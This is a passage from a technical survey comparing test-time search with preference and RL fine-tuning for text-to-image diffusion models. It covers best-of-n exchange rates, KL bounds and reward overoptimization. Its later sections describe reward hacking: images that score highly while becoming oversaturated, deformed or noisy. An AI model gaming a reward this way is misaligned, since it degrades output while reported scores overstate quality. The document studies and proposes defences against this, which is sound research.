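The same problem affects a test with a much larger budget. *Spectral Evolution Search* (Ye, Duan and colleagues, 2026) generates 200 images per prompt and searches over only the coarse, low-frequency part of the starting noise, which most influences a picture's structure. It repeatedly draws a batch of candidates, keeps the best and samples the next batch around them. The search raised HPS from 29.0 to 31.6 on SDXL tuned with DPO, and from 28.7 to 31.4 on SDXL tuned with SPO, a variant that optimizes preferences step by step.

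Those gains show that the searches raised the reward, but each search optimized the same reward that the study reported. They also suggest that, with heavy search, tuning can make almost no difference to the reward being searched. With the same budget, untuned SDXL reached 31.5, about the same as the two tuned models. That comparison is rough because ordinary SDXL images scored 27.3 in one experiment and 27.6 in the other, which suggests that the setups differed.

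There is better evidence that search still helps after modern fine-tuning. Bhatnagar used a vision-language model to choose among 16 images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium fine-tuned with Flow-GRPO. The share of correct images rose from 68.0% to 77.8%, according to two judges not used for the selection.

### How much depends on the opponent?

Extra compute helps mainly when it is used to generate several images and choose among them. *Test-Time Scaling of Text-to-Image Flow Matching Models* (Lian, Zhao and Schön, 2026) compares two ways of using four times the usual compute on Stable Diffusion 3. Running 200 denoising steps instead of 50 raised the HPSv2 score only from 0.302 to 0.303, while generating four 50-step images and keeping the one with the highest ImageReward score raised it to 0.310. A single image from a tuned model would therefore probably gain little from more steps, and a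 fair comparison with best-of-4 search would give the tuned model four candidates too.

The tuned checkpoints also used two early methods from 2023, Diffusion-DPO and DDPO, and preference tuning has improved since. *ToPO* (2026), a newer preference-tuning method, raises the GenEval score of Stable Diffusion v1.5 to 0.509, from 0.459 with Diffusion-DPO. Best-of-4 on the untuned model scored 0.524 in one of the search studies and 0.542 in the other, so newer tuning closes much of the gap while generating only one image per prompt. The exact size of the remaining gap is uncertain because the samplers and seeds differed. The evidence for progress is more mixed on SDXL, where *ToPO* had the highest GenEval average in its comparison and won most votes in a blind preference study, but roughly tied with Diffusion-DPO on T2I-CompBench, another test of complicated prompts.

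The purpose of the tuning also matters. DPO was trained on people's general preferences, which don't specifically target counting. Flow-GRPO was trained directly on GenEval's detector and, as Bhatnagar notes, raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.95. PSP reached only 0.747 on the larger Stable Diffusion 3.5. That comparison in turn favours fine-tuning, because Flow-GRPO used GenEval as its training reward, while PSP was guided by ImageReward.

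For a prompt that asks for four wolves, search's advantage over DPO mainly shows that general preference tuning is a weak way to teach counting. Search might not beat a model tuned with a counting reward.

### Newer base models

Search helps less when the first image is usually right. By the human ratings, PSP improved SDXL by 18 points but Stable Diffusion 3.5 by only 5. This is partly because the newer model had fewer mistakes to fix, but PSP also fixed a smaller share of them, about 25% compared with 39% for SDXL. Guimarães and Perona found that once ImageReward is high, raising it further does little to improve GenEval scores. A better method of picking images might therefore recover some of the lost gain.

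Resampling has an additional problem with flow models, which normally use deterministic samplers. Lian and colleagues tested FK steering on Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1-dev and Z-Image, a flow model from 2025. They averaged GenEval over all four particles without picking the best:

| Generator | Ordinary sampling | FK steering | Adapted method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.718 | 0.636 | 0.748 |
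| FLUX.1-dev | 0.663 | 0.467 | 0.673 |
| Z-Image | 0.756 | 0.628 | 0.775 |

FK steering made all three worse. The noise it needs is probably the cause, because a stochastic sampler without resampling lowered Stable Diffusion 3 even further, to 0.585. This also helps explain why FK steering did reasonably well on Stable Diffusion 3.5 in the study by Guimarães and Perona, who kept the added noise low.

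The adapted method, noise-rejuvenated SMC, keeps the deterministic sampler and adds randomness only when it copies particles. It mixes each copy's clean-image estimate with fresh noise at the current noise level, so the copies can develop differently. This helped most with counting, where the score rose from 0.67 to 0.75 on Stable Diffusion 3 and from 0.75 to 0.86 on Z-Image. But Z-Image's score on prompts about position fell from 0.47 to 0.42.

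Averaging over all particles understates what a user gets from keeping the best image. When Lian and colleagues instead kept the image with the highest ImageReward on the newer Stable Diffusion 3, the adapted method and best-of-4 both scored 0.310 on HPSv2 with 200 model evaluations. FK steering scored 0.297, below the 0.302 of a single ordinary image. Best-of-4 was the fastest at 14.6 seconds, compared with 18.7 for the adapted method and 18.5 for FK steering.

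Scores from different search studies are hard to compare because the studies differ in which images they count. Singhal and colleagues report the score of the best particle in their main comparison, Lian and colleagues mostly report the average of four images, and Rawal and colleagues average the scores of the four images that the reward model ranks highest. Search can therefore look better or worse against a tuned model's single image depending on which of these scores is used, even if the search method is the same.

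Most recent work on newer models also compares search methods with one another. *PromptSMC* (2026) has a language model reword the prompt so that copied particles develop differently. It compares this method with ordinary sampling and six other search methods on Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1-dev and Z-Image, but not with a preference-tuned version of any of these models.

GenEval 2 would be a better test than GenEval for these generators, but the studies of FK steering, PSP, noise-rejuvenated SMC, Spectral Evolution Search and *PromptSMC* all use older benchmarks. Fine-tuning studies have begun to use it. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) trains Qwen-Image-2512, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and FLUX.2 klein and has two different vision-language models answer the same GenEval 2 questions about each image, which makes it easy to spot gains that appear under only one judge. GenEval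 2 may be harder for search, because search can't select a correct image if the base model never generates one, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scored only 12.4 before Flow-DPPO's training.

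## How many base-model images is one RL-trained image worth?

The DPO-tuned models that lost to search had gained little on GenEval. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium gained much more from Flow-GRPO, which used reinforcement learning (RL) to train it on GenEval's own check, so search has a larger gap to close. Bhatnagar measured this gap as an exchange rate, the smallest N at which best-of-N on the base model is as accurate as one image from the RL model. Averaged over all test prompts, the exchange rate is about eight with a perfect picker and more than 32 with a real one. It is much lower for most prompts, but much higher for those that ask for a position, such as one object left of another.

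### The comparison

The RL model is the public Flow-GRPO checkpoint, and the 398 test prompts do not appear in its training data. Of these, 258 combine COCO objects in harder ways than the training prompts, as in "three books and four bottles". The other 140 use everyday objects that the reward's detector cannot recognise, such as a crown or a sunflower. All 398 prompts follow GenEval's wording, which may favour the RL model.

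The picker is InternVL3.5-8B, a vision-language model. It answers whether each image shows what the prompt describes, and the image with the highest probability of "yes" is selected. Two judges then check the selected image. One is a different vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, which answers separate questions about objects, numbers, colours and positions. The other applies GenEval's rules to the output of OWLv2, an object detector that was not used in the RL training. An image counts as correct only if both judges pass it.

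Before generating any test images, Bhatnagar fixed the picker, the budget of 16 images and a single primary test of whether best-of-16 matches one RL image. The two judges disagreed, so people labelled images for every prompt without knowing which model had made them. A second human check, with its plan fixed in advance, repeated the comparison on a new random draw of images.

### The overall gap

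According to the two judges, a single base-model image is correct for 41.2% of prompts and a single RL-trained image for 68.0%. Best-of-16 sampling from the base model reaches 58.8%, which is 9.3 points below RL (95% interval 5.7 to 12.8), and best-of-32 adds only 1.5 points. When people checked the images, best-of-16 trailed RL by less, 5.5 points in the first check and 6.5 in the second.

The two judges err in opposite directions. On the images from the first human check, best-of-16 scores 10.8 points below RL with the detector judge and 0.5 points above it with the vision-language judge. Among images that people called correct, the detector judge passed 90% from RL but 79% from best-of-16, mostly because of its colour check. The check uses the same colour classifier as the training reward, but replacing the classifier removed only part of the bias.

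The vision-language judge passed 35% of the best-of-16 images that people called wrong and 19% of the RL images that people called wrong. The picker had already chosen each best-of-16 image over 15 others, so the remaining mistakes tend to be ones that vision-language models overlook. Two more vision-language judges, one four times as large, showed the same bias. The human figures are therefore the best estimate of the gap.

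FLUX.1-dev and its own Flow-GRPO version show a similar gap of 8.1 points, but only according to the automatic judges. The result also depends on the RL run. Another public Flow-GRPO checkpoint of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, trained without a KL penalty, got only 58.1% of the prompts right, and best-of-16 matched it.

### Position prompts and the rest

The table shows the percentage of prompts for which people in the second check found a correct image. The last column instead shows how many base-model images one RL-trained image is worth with a perfect picker, according to the automatic judges.

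| Kind of prompt | Prompts | Best-of-16 | One RL image | Exchange rate, perfect picker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| five of one object | 18 | 56 | 61 | 8.5 |
| two kinds of object, each with a number | 60 | 33 | 15 | 1.7 |
| three objects | 60 | 85 | 85 | 1.7 |
| three objects, each with a colour | 60 | 72 | 80 | 5.5 |
| colour and position | 60 | 50 | 88 | more than 32 |
| position, new objects | 19 | 53 | 95 | more than 32 |
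| other prompts with new objects | 121 | 98 | 98 | about 2 to 15 |

On the 79 position prompts, best-of-16 scores 39 points lower than one RL image. On the other 319 prompts, it scores 1.6 points higher, which could easily be chance. The overall gap therefore depends on the share of position prompts in a test, which is 20% here and 18% in GenEval.

The RL model does surprisingly badly when a prompt gives numbers for two kinds of object. This may be because its training prompts count only one kind at a time, but Bhatnagar did not test this. On the 26 prompts that give one number for an object the reward's detector does not recognize, such as "Four wolves in the park", best-of-16 and the RL model each got 25 right.

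In another check, a person looked through up to eight base images per prompt for a correct one. The person found one for 52% of position prompts, while one RL image was correct for 92%. For the other prompts, the first three base images included a correct one in 76% of cases, the same share as for one RL image. This method may favour the base model, because a lenient label on any of its images counts as a success, while the RL model has only one image. The tie after three images is therefore less certain, but such a bias cannot explain why the base model is so far behind on position prompts.

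### Drawing a correct image and finding it

Best-of-n can fail because none of the n images is correct, or because the picker chooses a wrong one. If each image is correct with probability p, the chance that at least one of n is correct is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 0.2, this is 0.49 with three images and 0.97 with 16. It is an upper limit that only a perfect picker reaches.

The formula holds for a single prompt but can mislead when p is an average over prompts. Suppose the base model succeeds 40% of the time on half of the prompts and never on the other half. The average is still 0.2, but 16 images per prompt would solve only about half of the prompts instead of 97%. For position prompts, one base image is correct 16% of the time on average. If these prompts were all equally hard, 16 images would solve 94% of them, but the actual figure is 58%.

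The next table separates the two kinds of failure, using the automatic judges.

| Percentage of prompts | Position | No position |
|---|---|---|
| one base image is correct | 16 | 48 |
| at least one of 16 base images is correct | 58 | 80 |
| the picker's choice from 16 is correct | 40 | 63 |
| one RL image is correct | 78 | 66 |

When the prompt doesn't specify a position, at least one of the 16 base-model images is correct more often than a single RL image is, so a better picker could put best-of-16 ahead. Best-of-16 would still trail by 20 points on prompts that do specify one, even with a perfect picker.

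The two problems also make each other worse. Suppose a picker accepts 95% of correct images and 10% of wrong ones, then chooses at random among those it accepted. If 20% of the images are correct, it accepts 19 correct and 8 wrong ones out of every 100, and its choice is correct about 70% of the time. If only 2% are correct, it accepts about 2 correct and 10 wrong ones, and its choice is correct about 16% of the time. Drawing more images does not change these proportions.

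The results on the 156 hardest prompts, many of which don't specify a position, show this limit. For 77% of these prompts, at least one of 128 base images is correct, but the picker selects a correct one for only 31%. A single image from the RL-trained model is correct for 36%.

A larger picker, with 38 billion parameters, reduced the gap in human judgments across all prompts from 6.5 to 2.3 points. Part of that was probably luck, because over all possible draws the automatic judges rate its choices less than one point better. A smarter search gained only 1.8 points for about the same compute as best-of-16. It started 32 seeds, scored them partway and finished the best four, much as PSP does.

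Search does better when the reward reliably identifies the best image. For prompts that ask for text in the picture, a text-recognition program can compare the words in the image with those requested. When that program selects the best image, it takes 5.6 base-model images to match one from a Flow-GRPO model trained on the same reward. This result relies on one automatic judge, without a human check.

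### Does RL make new images possible?

Bhatnagar also counted the prompts that only one of the models solved within 128 tries. There were 20 for the RL model and 3 for the base model. With 1,024 tries, the base model solved 10 of those 20. Eight of the other 10 combine a position with unusual colours, such as "a green laptop left of a pink pizza". A person checked only the base-model images that both judges had passed, so the base model may have solved more.

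These results suggest that correct images are very rare rather than impossible. If one image in 500 is correct, 128 tries will produce a correct one 23% of the time, and 1,024 tries 87% of the time. But in practice a user cannot generate a thousand images for one prompt, and a picker would probably miss the correct one.

In theory, RL with a yes/no reward should produce the reward-tilted distribution, which multiplies the odds of a correct image by the same factor, exp(1/β), for every prompt. The measured factor averages about six, which would raise a prompt's success rate from 30% to 72%, or from 1% to 6%. When successes are rare, generating N base images multiplies the chance of getting at least one correct image by about N, so a sixfold rise in the odds would make one RL image worth at most about six base images.

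With a uniform factor, the RL model would get 61.5% of the prompts right, but it got 68.0%, with larger gains where the base model was weak. Only a small part of the difference comes from how Bhatnagar estimated the factor.

Most of the improvement comes from the early sampling steps. On 33 prompts with large gains, Bhatnagar let one model start an image and the other finish it. When the RL model ran the first 8 of 40 steps and the base model ran the rest, 89% of the gain remained. In the opposite order, 30% remained. Early steps determine the layout, which is consistent with the RL model's large advantage on positions.

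### Why search won against preference tuning

Bhatnagar's results are compatible with the FK steering and PSP studies, in which search beat DPO-tuned models. Those models were trained on general preferences, while Flow-GRPO was trained with a reward for the same properties that were tested, on prompts worded like the test prompts. This close match between training and test probably matters more than the difference between RL and DPO as methods.

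An RL-trained image also scores lower than the best of a few base-model images when the training prompts are a poor match for the test prompts. *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?* (Wang and Ying, 2026) took models trained on the original GenEval and tested them on the harder prompts of GenEval 2. The benchmark's own score chose the best image, so these figures assume perfect selection. QUPO is the paper's modified version of Flow-GRPO.

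| Images drawn | Base model | Flow-GRPO | QUPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.180 | 0.235 | 0.229 |
| 4 | 0.337 | 0.373 | 0.384 |
| 16 | 0.498 | 0.507 | 0.533 |
| 32 | 0.568 | 0.566 | 0.596 |
| 128 | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.700 |

The best of four base-model images easily beats a single Flow-GRPO image. Even when both models generate the same number of images, the base model catches up at about 32 each. It also caught up when one vision-language model picked the images and another scored them, so perfect selection is not the only reason.

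Wang and Ying explain the reversal by looking at all the images a model makes for a prompt, ordered from worst to best. Let Q(u) be the reward at position u in that order, where u runs from 0 to 1. The expected reward of best-of-N is then

∫₀¹ Q(u)·N·uᴺ⁻¹ du

Every position has equal weight when N = 1, but the best tenth of the images has 81% of the weight when N = 16. RL can therefore raise the average by improving typical images and still fall behind the base model at large N if the rare excellent images become worse or less common. QUPO rewards an image for how much it improves the best of k images, for every k up to 16, and it stayed ahead of the base model even at N = 128.

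The reversal does not always happen. On Bhatnagar's prompts, the RL model was still 11.8 points ahead when both models drew 32 images and a perfect picker chose the best one. In Wang and Ying's text-rendering tests, RL's lead shrank but did not disappear, and after training on PickScore, its lead on HPSv2 stayed about the same.

The result is very different when the training prompts resemble the test prompts. Ping and colleagues generated 20,000 training prompts from GenEval 2's templates and used the GenEval 2 score as the reward. The table gives GenEval 2 scores for one image, on a scale of 0 to 100. CPS is a sampler that adds less noise during training.

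| Model | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | The same, several rewards | FLUX.1-dev |
|---|---|---|---|
| before RL | 12.4 | 12.4 | 23.3 |
| Flow-GRPO | 56.6 | 39.9 | 87.8 |
| Flow-DPPO | 78.9 | 48.1 | 90.7 |
| Flow-DPPO with CPS | 84.1 | 51.6 | 91.6 |

On the same scale, the base model's best of 32 images scored 56.8 in Wang and Ying's tests, and its best of 128 scored 68.5. One image from this version of Flow-GRPO is therefore worth about 32 base images if the highest-scoring one is always picked, and one from Flow-DPPO is worth more than 128. The comparison is rough because the base model scored 12.4 in one study and 18.0 in the other. The RL models were also trained on the score in the table, so these numbers may overstate how much the pictures improved.

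## Which overoptimizes the reward sooner?

The risk of overoptimization grows as a method moves further from the base model, because reward models are trained mostly on ordinary images and score unusual ones less reliably. Best-of-n can move only a short, known distance from the base model. Noise optimization and reinforcement learning have no such limit, and both can ruin images while the measured reward keeps rising.

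### How far each method can move

The distance for best-of-n follows from a short calculation. Suppose no two images have exactly the same reward, and let u be the share of base-model images that score below image x. For x to win, the other n − 1 images must all score lower, which happens with probability uⁿ⁻¹. Any of the n draws could be the winner, so

q(x) = n·uⁿ⁻¹·p(x)

The KL divergence is the average of log(q/p) over the winning images:

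KL = log n + (n − 1)·E_q[ log u ]

Among ordinary images, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Among winners it has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so the average of log u is

∫₀¹ n·uⁿ⁻¹·log u du = −1/n

and therefore

KL(best-of-n‖p) = log n − (n − 1)/n

This gives 0.64 for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and 3.86 for n = 128, regardless of the generator or the reward. Each doubling of n adds less than 0.7.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for models with finitely many outputs, log n − (n − 1)/n is an upper bound on the KL divergence of best-of-n from the base model. The bound is nearly exact when every output is very improbable. With a yes/no reward, many images tie, and the true divergence can be much lower. If the reward checks for four wolves and the base model draws them 30% of the time, best-of-16 has a KL divergence of 1.18, compared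 with a bound of 1.84. The divergence cannot exceed log(1/0.3), or about 1.20, for any n.

The reward-tilted distribution reaches any given average reward with the smallest possible KL divergence from the base model, so we can use it to measure how far best-of-n is from optimal. Suppose the base model's rewards follow a standard normal distribution. Tilting then moves the mean to m = 1/β, leaves the variance unchanged and has a KL divergence of m²/2. The best of 16 images has an average reward of 1.766. The tilt reaches the same average with a KL divergence of 1.766²/2 ≈ 1.56, compared with 1.84 for best-of-16. With a divergence of 1.84, the tilt would reach an average of 1.92. Best-of-n is therefore close to optimal here, though real rewards need not be normal. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) found clear departures from normality in the tails, which matter most when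 n is large.

Best-of-n can make an image at most n times as likely as it is under the base model, which also limits how often rare flaws appear. If one in 10,000 base images consists of grey smudges that the wolf detector misclassifies as a wolf, best-of-16 returns such an image at most 16 times in 10,000. FK steering has a similar but looser limit. With four particles, each resampling makes at most four copies of a particle, so four resamplings and a final choice can make an image at most 4⁵ = 1,024 times as likely.

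Noise optimization has no such cap, because it follows the reward's gradient and can reach images that the base model would almost never generate. Reinforcement learning has no cap either, and how far it moves the model depends on the KL penalty, the learning rate and when training stops.

### DAS against fine-tuning

Kim and colleagues designed DAS, which combines particles with guidance, to raise rewards without overoptimizing them. They compared it with fine-tuning and ordinary guidance on Stable Diffusion v1.5. One experiment optimized the aesthetic score for pictures of animals, and the other optimized PickScore for more general prompts. Both used new prompts for testing, with HPSv2 and ImageReward as held-out rewards. Kim and colleagues measured variety by the entropy of the images' CLIP representations and by the average perceptual difference between pairs of images.

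The fine-tuning methods were DDPO, AlignProp with and without a KL penalty, TDPO and, for PickScore only, Diffusion-DPO. TDPO comes from *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (2024) and is meant to resist overoptimization without early stopping or a KL penalty. The steering methods without particles were three guidance methods, DPS, FreeDoM and MPGD.

Most fine-tuned models had high target rewards but low held-out rewards and little variety. For the prompt "crocodile", their pictures had similar colours and backgrounds and no longer looked much like the base model's crocodiles. Adding a KL penalty to AlignProp barely changed this. TDPO still overoptimized the aesthetic score, and it raised PickScore too little when that was the target. The guidance methods kept the variety and the held-out rewards but hardly raised the target reward.

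DAS matched or beat the fine-tuned models on the target and kept the held-out rewards and variety close to those of the guidance methods. With PickScore as the target, it clearly beat the fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion v1.5 on every measure. The table shows what DAS added to that generator and, in a separate test, to SDXL:

| | PickScore (target) | HPSv2 | ImageReward | CLIP entropy | Difference between pairs |
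|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.5 | 0.220 | 0.284 | 0.41 | 46.0 | 0.66 |
| with DAS | 0.256 | 0.303 | 1.06 | 46.0 | 0.65 |
| SDXL | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.82 | 46.1 | 0.57 |
| SDXL with Diffusion-DPO | 0.23 | 0.29 | 1.24 | 46.7 | 0.61 |
| SDXL with DAS | 0.25 | 0.31 | 1.40 | 46.1 | 0.61 |

The SDXL rows also show that fine-tuning does not always overoptimize. Diffusion-DPO raised ImageReward by half without losing variety. It learns from a fixed set of preferences, so training never rewards it for odd images it generates.

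DAS probably does not avoid overoptimization by keeping the KL divergence small. If it sampled exactly from the reward-tilted distribution, the KL divergence could be as large as the gain in reward divided by β. In the PickScore experiment, the gain was 0.036 and β was 0.0001, so this upper limit is 360, about a hundred times the value for best-of-128. A large KL divergence does not prove that the pictures are worse, because harmless changes also increase it.

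Increasing the guidance strength gradually matters more than adding particles. When Kim and colleagues applied the reward at full strength from the first step, ImageReward was low even with 32 particles. With the gradual schedule, four or eight particles were enough to raise both the aesthetic score and ImageReward. Without it, early errors in the clean-image estimate and the small number of particles made steering overoptimize.

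The comparison with fine-tuning has a weakness. Kim and colleagues recommend a search over values of β for DAS, while the fine-tuned models ran for 200 epochs with settings close to their published defaults. Each fine-tuned model appears as one point, though training passes through a range of rewards. An earlier DDPO checkpoint might have had a lower target reward and better images. For AlignProp, the comparison did use checkpoints from before its images collapsed.

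### Noise optimization can fail worse than fine-tuning

Zhai and colleagues found severe overoptimization in DNO, which improves an image by adjusting its noise. When the prompt was for a fly and the reward was the aesthetic score, DNO produced an attractive picture with no fly in it. With a prompt for a white cat and a reward for darkness, the image turned almost black and the cat disappeared.

The MIRA paper also compared DNO with MIRA and with fine-tuned models on 45 animal prompts. GPT-4o judged whether each method's image was better than the one from untuned Stable Diffusion v1.5. CLIPScore measures how well an image fits its prompt.

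| Method | Aesthetic score (target) | CLIPScore | Wins against the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| base model | 5.37 | – | – |
| DDPO | 5.62 | 24.9 | 51% |
| Diffusion-DPO | 5.93 | 25.3 | 49% |
| D3PO | 6.03 | 23.3 | 53% |
| best-of-50 | 6.11 | 24.1 | 56% |
| DNO | 9.04 | 23.0 | 42% |
| MIRA | 5.65 | 26.0 | 60% |

DNO had by far the highest reward, the worst fit to the prompt and the lowest win rate. With 45 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points, so most of the differences in win rate could be due to chance. GPT-4o's instructions were also to avoid overly vibrant colours and sharpening, which counts against images like DNO's. But in a study with 100 participants, people also preferred MIRA's images to DNO's, about 80% of the time.

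DNO already penalizes implausible noise, but similar noise can still produce very different images, so MIRA penalizes a change in the images instead. It minimizes

−r(x₀) + β·(S₀ − S), where S = Σₜ σₜ²·‖s(xₜ)‖²

Here s is the direction toward more probable images, as before, and σₜ² is the variance of the sampler's noise. S adds up the squared size of s along the current path, and S₀ is the same sum for the original noise. The difference is only a rough substitute for the KL divergence between the two sets of possible images, since it can be negative, unlike a KL divergence. Zhai and colleagues leave the question of how tight it is to later work.

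MIRA kept the images closer to the base model's than DNO did. On CMMD, a measure of the distance between two sets of images, DNO's images drifted by 0.281 and MIRA's by 0.063. More sampling steps raised DNO's reward further, probably because each step gave it more noise to optimize, while MIRA's reward stayed nearly flat.

MIRA gives up more of the gain on some rewards than on others. It kept about 85% of DNO's gain in brightness and darkness and won around 90% of comparisons with the base model. On the aesthetic score it gained only 0.28, less than half as much as best-of-50. So MIRA avoids overoptimizing aesthetics partly because it raises the score very little. When Zhai and colleagues gave other steering methods the same running time, MIRA won 53% of aesthetic comparisons against best-of-50 but only 38% against DAS with eight particles.

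### A high reward that buys little

Overoptimization can also be milder, when the reward rises a lot but the picture improves only a little. *Direct Trajectory Optimization for Inference-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides an example. Its method, DTO, treats the noise prediction at every step as a free variable, so the gradient passes only through the sampler's simple arithmetic and not through the network. On Stable Diffusion v1.5, an image takes 17 seconds, compared with 427 for DNO.

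Changing the predictions freely soon leads away from realistic images. After each update, DTO therefore runs the sampler again and mixes the changed prediction ε with the network's own prediction ε′:

ε̂ = ε′ + w·(ε − ε′)

The weight w rises from 0 to 0.5 during the first half of the steps and is 1 after that. The first half settles the layout. Without this correction, HPSv2 on Stable Diffusion v1.5 rose from 23.5 to 44.5, but ImageReward fell from 0.02 to −0.04 and the pictures became visibly noisy. With the correction, HPSv2 reached 40.8 and ImageReward reached 0.70.

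Zhang and colleagues also optimized three different rewards on Stable Diffusion 3. ImageReward is held out in every row:

| Optimized reward | Score of base model | Best-of-10 | DTO | ImageReward, best-of-10 | ImageReward, DTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 29.7 | 32.1 | 43.8 | 1.269 | 1.289 |
| PickScore | 22.3 | 23.0 | 28.5 | 1.257 | 1.223 |
| CLIPScore | 29.5 | 32.0 | 45.6 | 1.216 | 1.128 |

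When optimizing HPSv2, DTO raised it six times as much as best-of-10 did, but its lead on ImageReward (1.105 for the base model) was small enough to be chance (p = 0.17). When optimizing either of the other two rewards, DTO raised the target far more than best-of-10 did but ended up with a lower ImageReward.

The PickScore results are more favourable to DTO. When DTO optimized HPSv2, PickScore rose from 22.3 to 24.5, compared with 22.8 for best-of-10. But PickScore is a weak check on HPSv2. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* that both are versions of CLIP fine-tuned on human preferences, while ImageReward is built on a different network. An image that exploits a weakness in one CLIP-based reward may exploit it in the other too.

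Two people rated 50 Stable Diffusion 3 images per method on a scale from 1 to 5. DTO's images averaged 4.26, compared with 4.14 for best-of-10 and 4.04 for the base model. DTO's gain over the base model may be real, but it is small, and the measured reward overstates it.

### Reward hacking in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has the same problem, but the damage is in the model's weights, so it affects every later image. In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) call a reward hackable if some model that maximizes it has lower true quality than the base model. In their example, training with Flow-GRPO to produce legible text raises the text-recognition score but makes the images noisy, with blurred backgrounds.

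The signs depend on the reward. Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro, which builds an image from a sequence of tokens instead of denoising it, with several rewards:

- With HPS, the preference score, colours became vivid and then oversaturated, and objects matched the prompt less well. The run's scores began to collapse shortly after 1,200 training steps.
- With an object detector, scenes became simpler, with the requested objects in the centre. Detection improved, but preference and aesthetic scores fell.
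- With both together, the changes were more moderate, but the colours were still too strong.

Every version also produced deformed objects, such as bent tennis rackets, extra limbs and a human body with a bear's head. To find out why, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, each pair with the same prompt but only one image with such a flaw, and checked which image each reward scored higher. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy, and a tie counts as half.

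| Reward | Prefers the image without the flaw |
|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic score | 42% |
| HPS | 53% |
| object detector | 58% |
| ImageReward | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 80% |

ArtifactReward is a proposed remedy for reward overoptimization. It uses a vision-language model to check whether the image contains unrealistic flaws. A program refined the question given to the model, using about 200 labelled images. Adding ArtifactReward to HPS during training raised realism on a separate benchmark from 0.45 to 0.58 but lowered the aesthetic rating from 0.61 to 0.55.

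The steering studies above use ImageReward as a held-out reward. At 68%, it misses about a third of these flaws, so a good ImageReward score doesn't rule out extra limbs.

The usual defence is a KL penalty, but it keeps rare kinds of good pictures rare, because images with the same reward keep their relative probabilities from the base model. He et al. also found that the penalty increasingly slows training as the model improves. GARDO therefore applies it only to images with suspicious rewards. Suppose an image beats 95% of its batch on text recognition, but only 20% on the aesthetic score and 30% on ImageReward. The text recognition figure is 70 points above the 25% average of the other two, which suggests that the high reward is a mistake. Penalizing the roughly 10% of images with the largest gaps was enough to prevent reward hacking in their experiments.

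GARDO also periodically replaces the reference model with a recent version of the model being trained. This keeps the penalty from blocking progress, but it no longer ties the model to its starting point, so the total distance from that point can keep growing.

The survey of GRPO methods by Liu and colleagues sets these two defences beside several others:

| Defence | What it changes | Reported effect |
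|---|---|---|
| GRPO-Guard | rescales probability ratios that drift below 1, where ordinary clipping stops working | steadier training |
| DDRL | adds a forward KL penalty that keeps real images probable | held up in over a million GPU-hours of training and 10,000 human evaluations |
| ConsistentRFT | trains on images at several levels of detail and keeps updates consistent across steps | 49% fewer visual flaws, 38% fewer errors of content |
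| CPS | removes excess noise from the sampler, since a reward model may mistake it for texture | more stable training |
| GDRO | trains on a fixed set of images | no new images that could exploit the reward |

The results in the table come from separate experiments with different models and rewards, so they can't show which defence works best. The defences also address different causes. GRPO-Guard and CPS repair the training procedure, but even in a stable run, the model can still learn to produce oversaturated images if the reward scores them higher. ArtifactReward corrects the reward itself, but only for the kinds of flaws it can detect.

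### Comparing methods at the same reward

Testing which method overoptimizes sooner requires comparing picture quality at the same reward or the same KL divergence. Most of these studies compare methods on a different basis. Kim and colleagues compare finished models in their main experiment, Zhai and colleagues fix the number of rounds or the running time, and Zhang and colleagues mostly fix the number of reward evaluations. A method that produces a higher reward and worse pictures in these comparisons may only have optimized the reward further.

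Another experiment by Kim and colleagues comes closer to a fair test. It allowed only 1,024 aesthetic scores for training a substitute reward. SEIKO, a fine-tuning method, backpropagated this reward into the model's weights with a KL penalty, while DAS used it to steer the model without changing the weights. In one version, the two methods reached similar aesthetic scores, 6.88 for SEIKO and 6.77 for DAS, but ImageReward was −0.31 for SEIKO and 1.25 for DAS. DAS's images were also more varied. This is the best evidence here that fine-tuning overoptimizes sooner, though the experiment covers only one reward and one kind of fine-tuning, and DAS's developers ran it.

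Steering methods also differ from one another at similar rewards. The next table lists Zhang and colleagues' results for Stable Diffusion v1.5 in order of the optimized reward. DATE is a steering method that adjusts the prompt's numerical representation. As before, two people rated 50 images per method.

| Method | HPSv2 (optimized) | ImageReward (held out) | Human rating, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
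| base model | 23.5 | 0.02 | 3.00 |
| best-of-10 | 27.5 | 0.57 | 3.31 |
| best-of-20 | 28.1 | 0.64 | – |
| DATE | 29.2 | 0.34 | 3.36 |
| DNO | 33.7 | 0.59 | 3.33 |
| changing only the finished image | 34.1 | 0.26 | – |
| DTO | 40.8 | 0.70 | 3.60 |
| DTO without the correction | 44.5 | −0.04 | – |

Best-of-20 has a lower HPSv2 than DATE but nearly twice the ImageReward. DNO and direct changes to the finished image reach almost the same HPSv2, but DNO's ImageReward is more than twice as high, presumably because the network still has to generate its images. DTO's HPSv2 is 13 points higher than best-of-20's, but its ImageReward is only 0.06 higher. A point of HPSv2 gained by choosing among ordinary images therefore raises ImageReward much more than a point gained by following the gradient, but best-of-n's HPSv2 stops rising early.

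None of these experiments holds the KL divergence fixed, because it is hard to compute for finished images, as *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2026) points out. Best-of-n is the exception, since its KL divergence can be calculated from n alone. The divergence is easier to measure for language models because they give the probability of every response, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) could track best-of-n and reinforcement learning as the divergence grew.

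## Which keeps more variety in the images?

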